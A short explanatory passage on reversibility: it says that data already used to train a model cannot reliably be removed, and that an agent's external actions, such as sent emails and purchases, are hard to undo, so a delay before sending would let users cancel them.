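Training creates a more lasting copy. Anthropic lets users choose whether it may use their conversations to train its models. Users who turn this off can keep later conversations out of training, but nobody has a reliable way to remove one person's data from a model already trained on it.

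An agent's external actions are often the hardest to reverse. A shop may accept a return and a colleague may agree to delete an email, but neither has to. Anthropic holds users responsible for messages Claude sends and purchases it makes on their behalf. A short delay before an agent sends an email would help more than revoking its access later, because the user could still cancel the email. Some email services already give people a few seconds to cancel a message, and an agent working unattended could often wait an hour.
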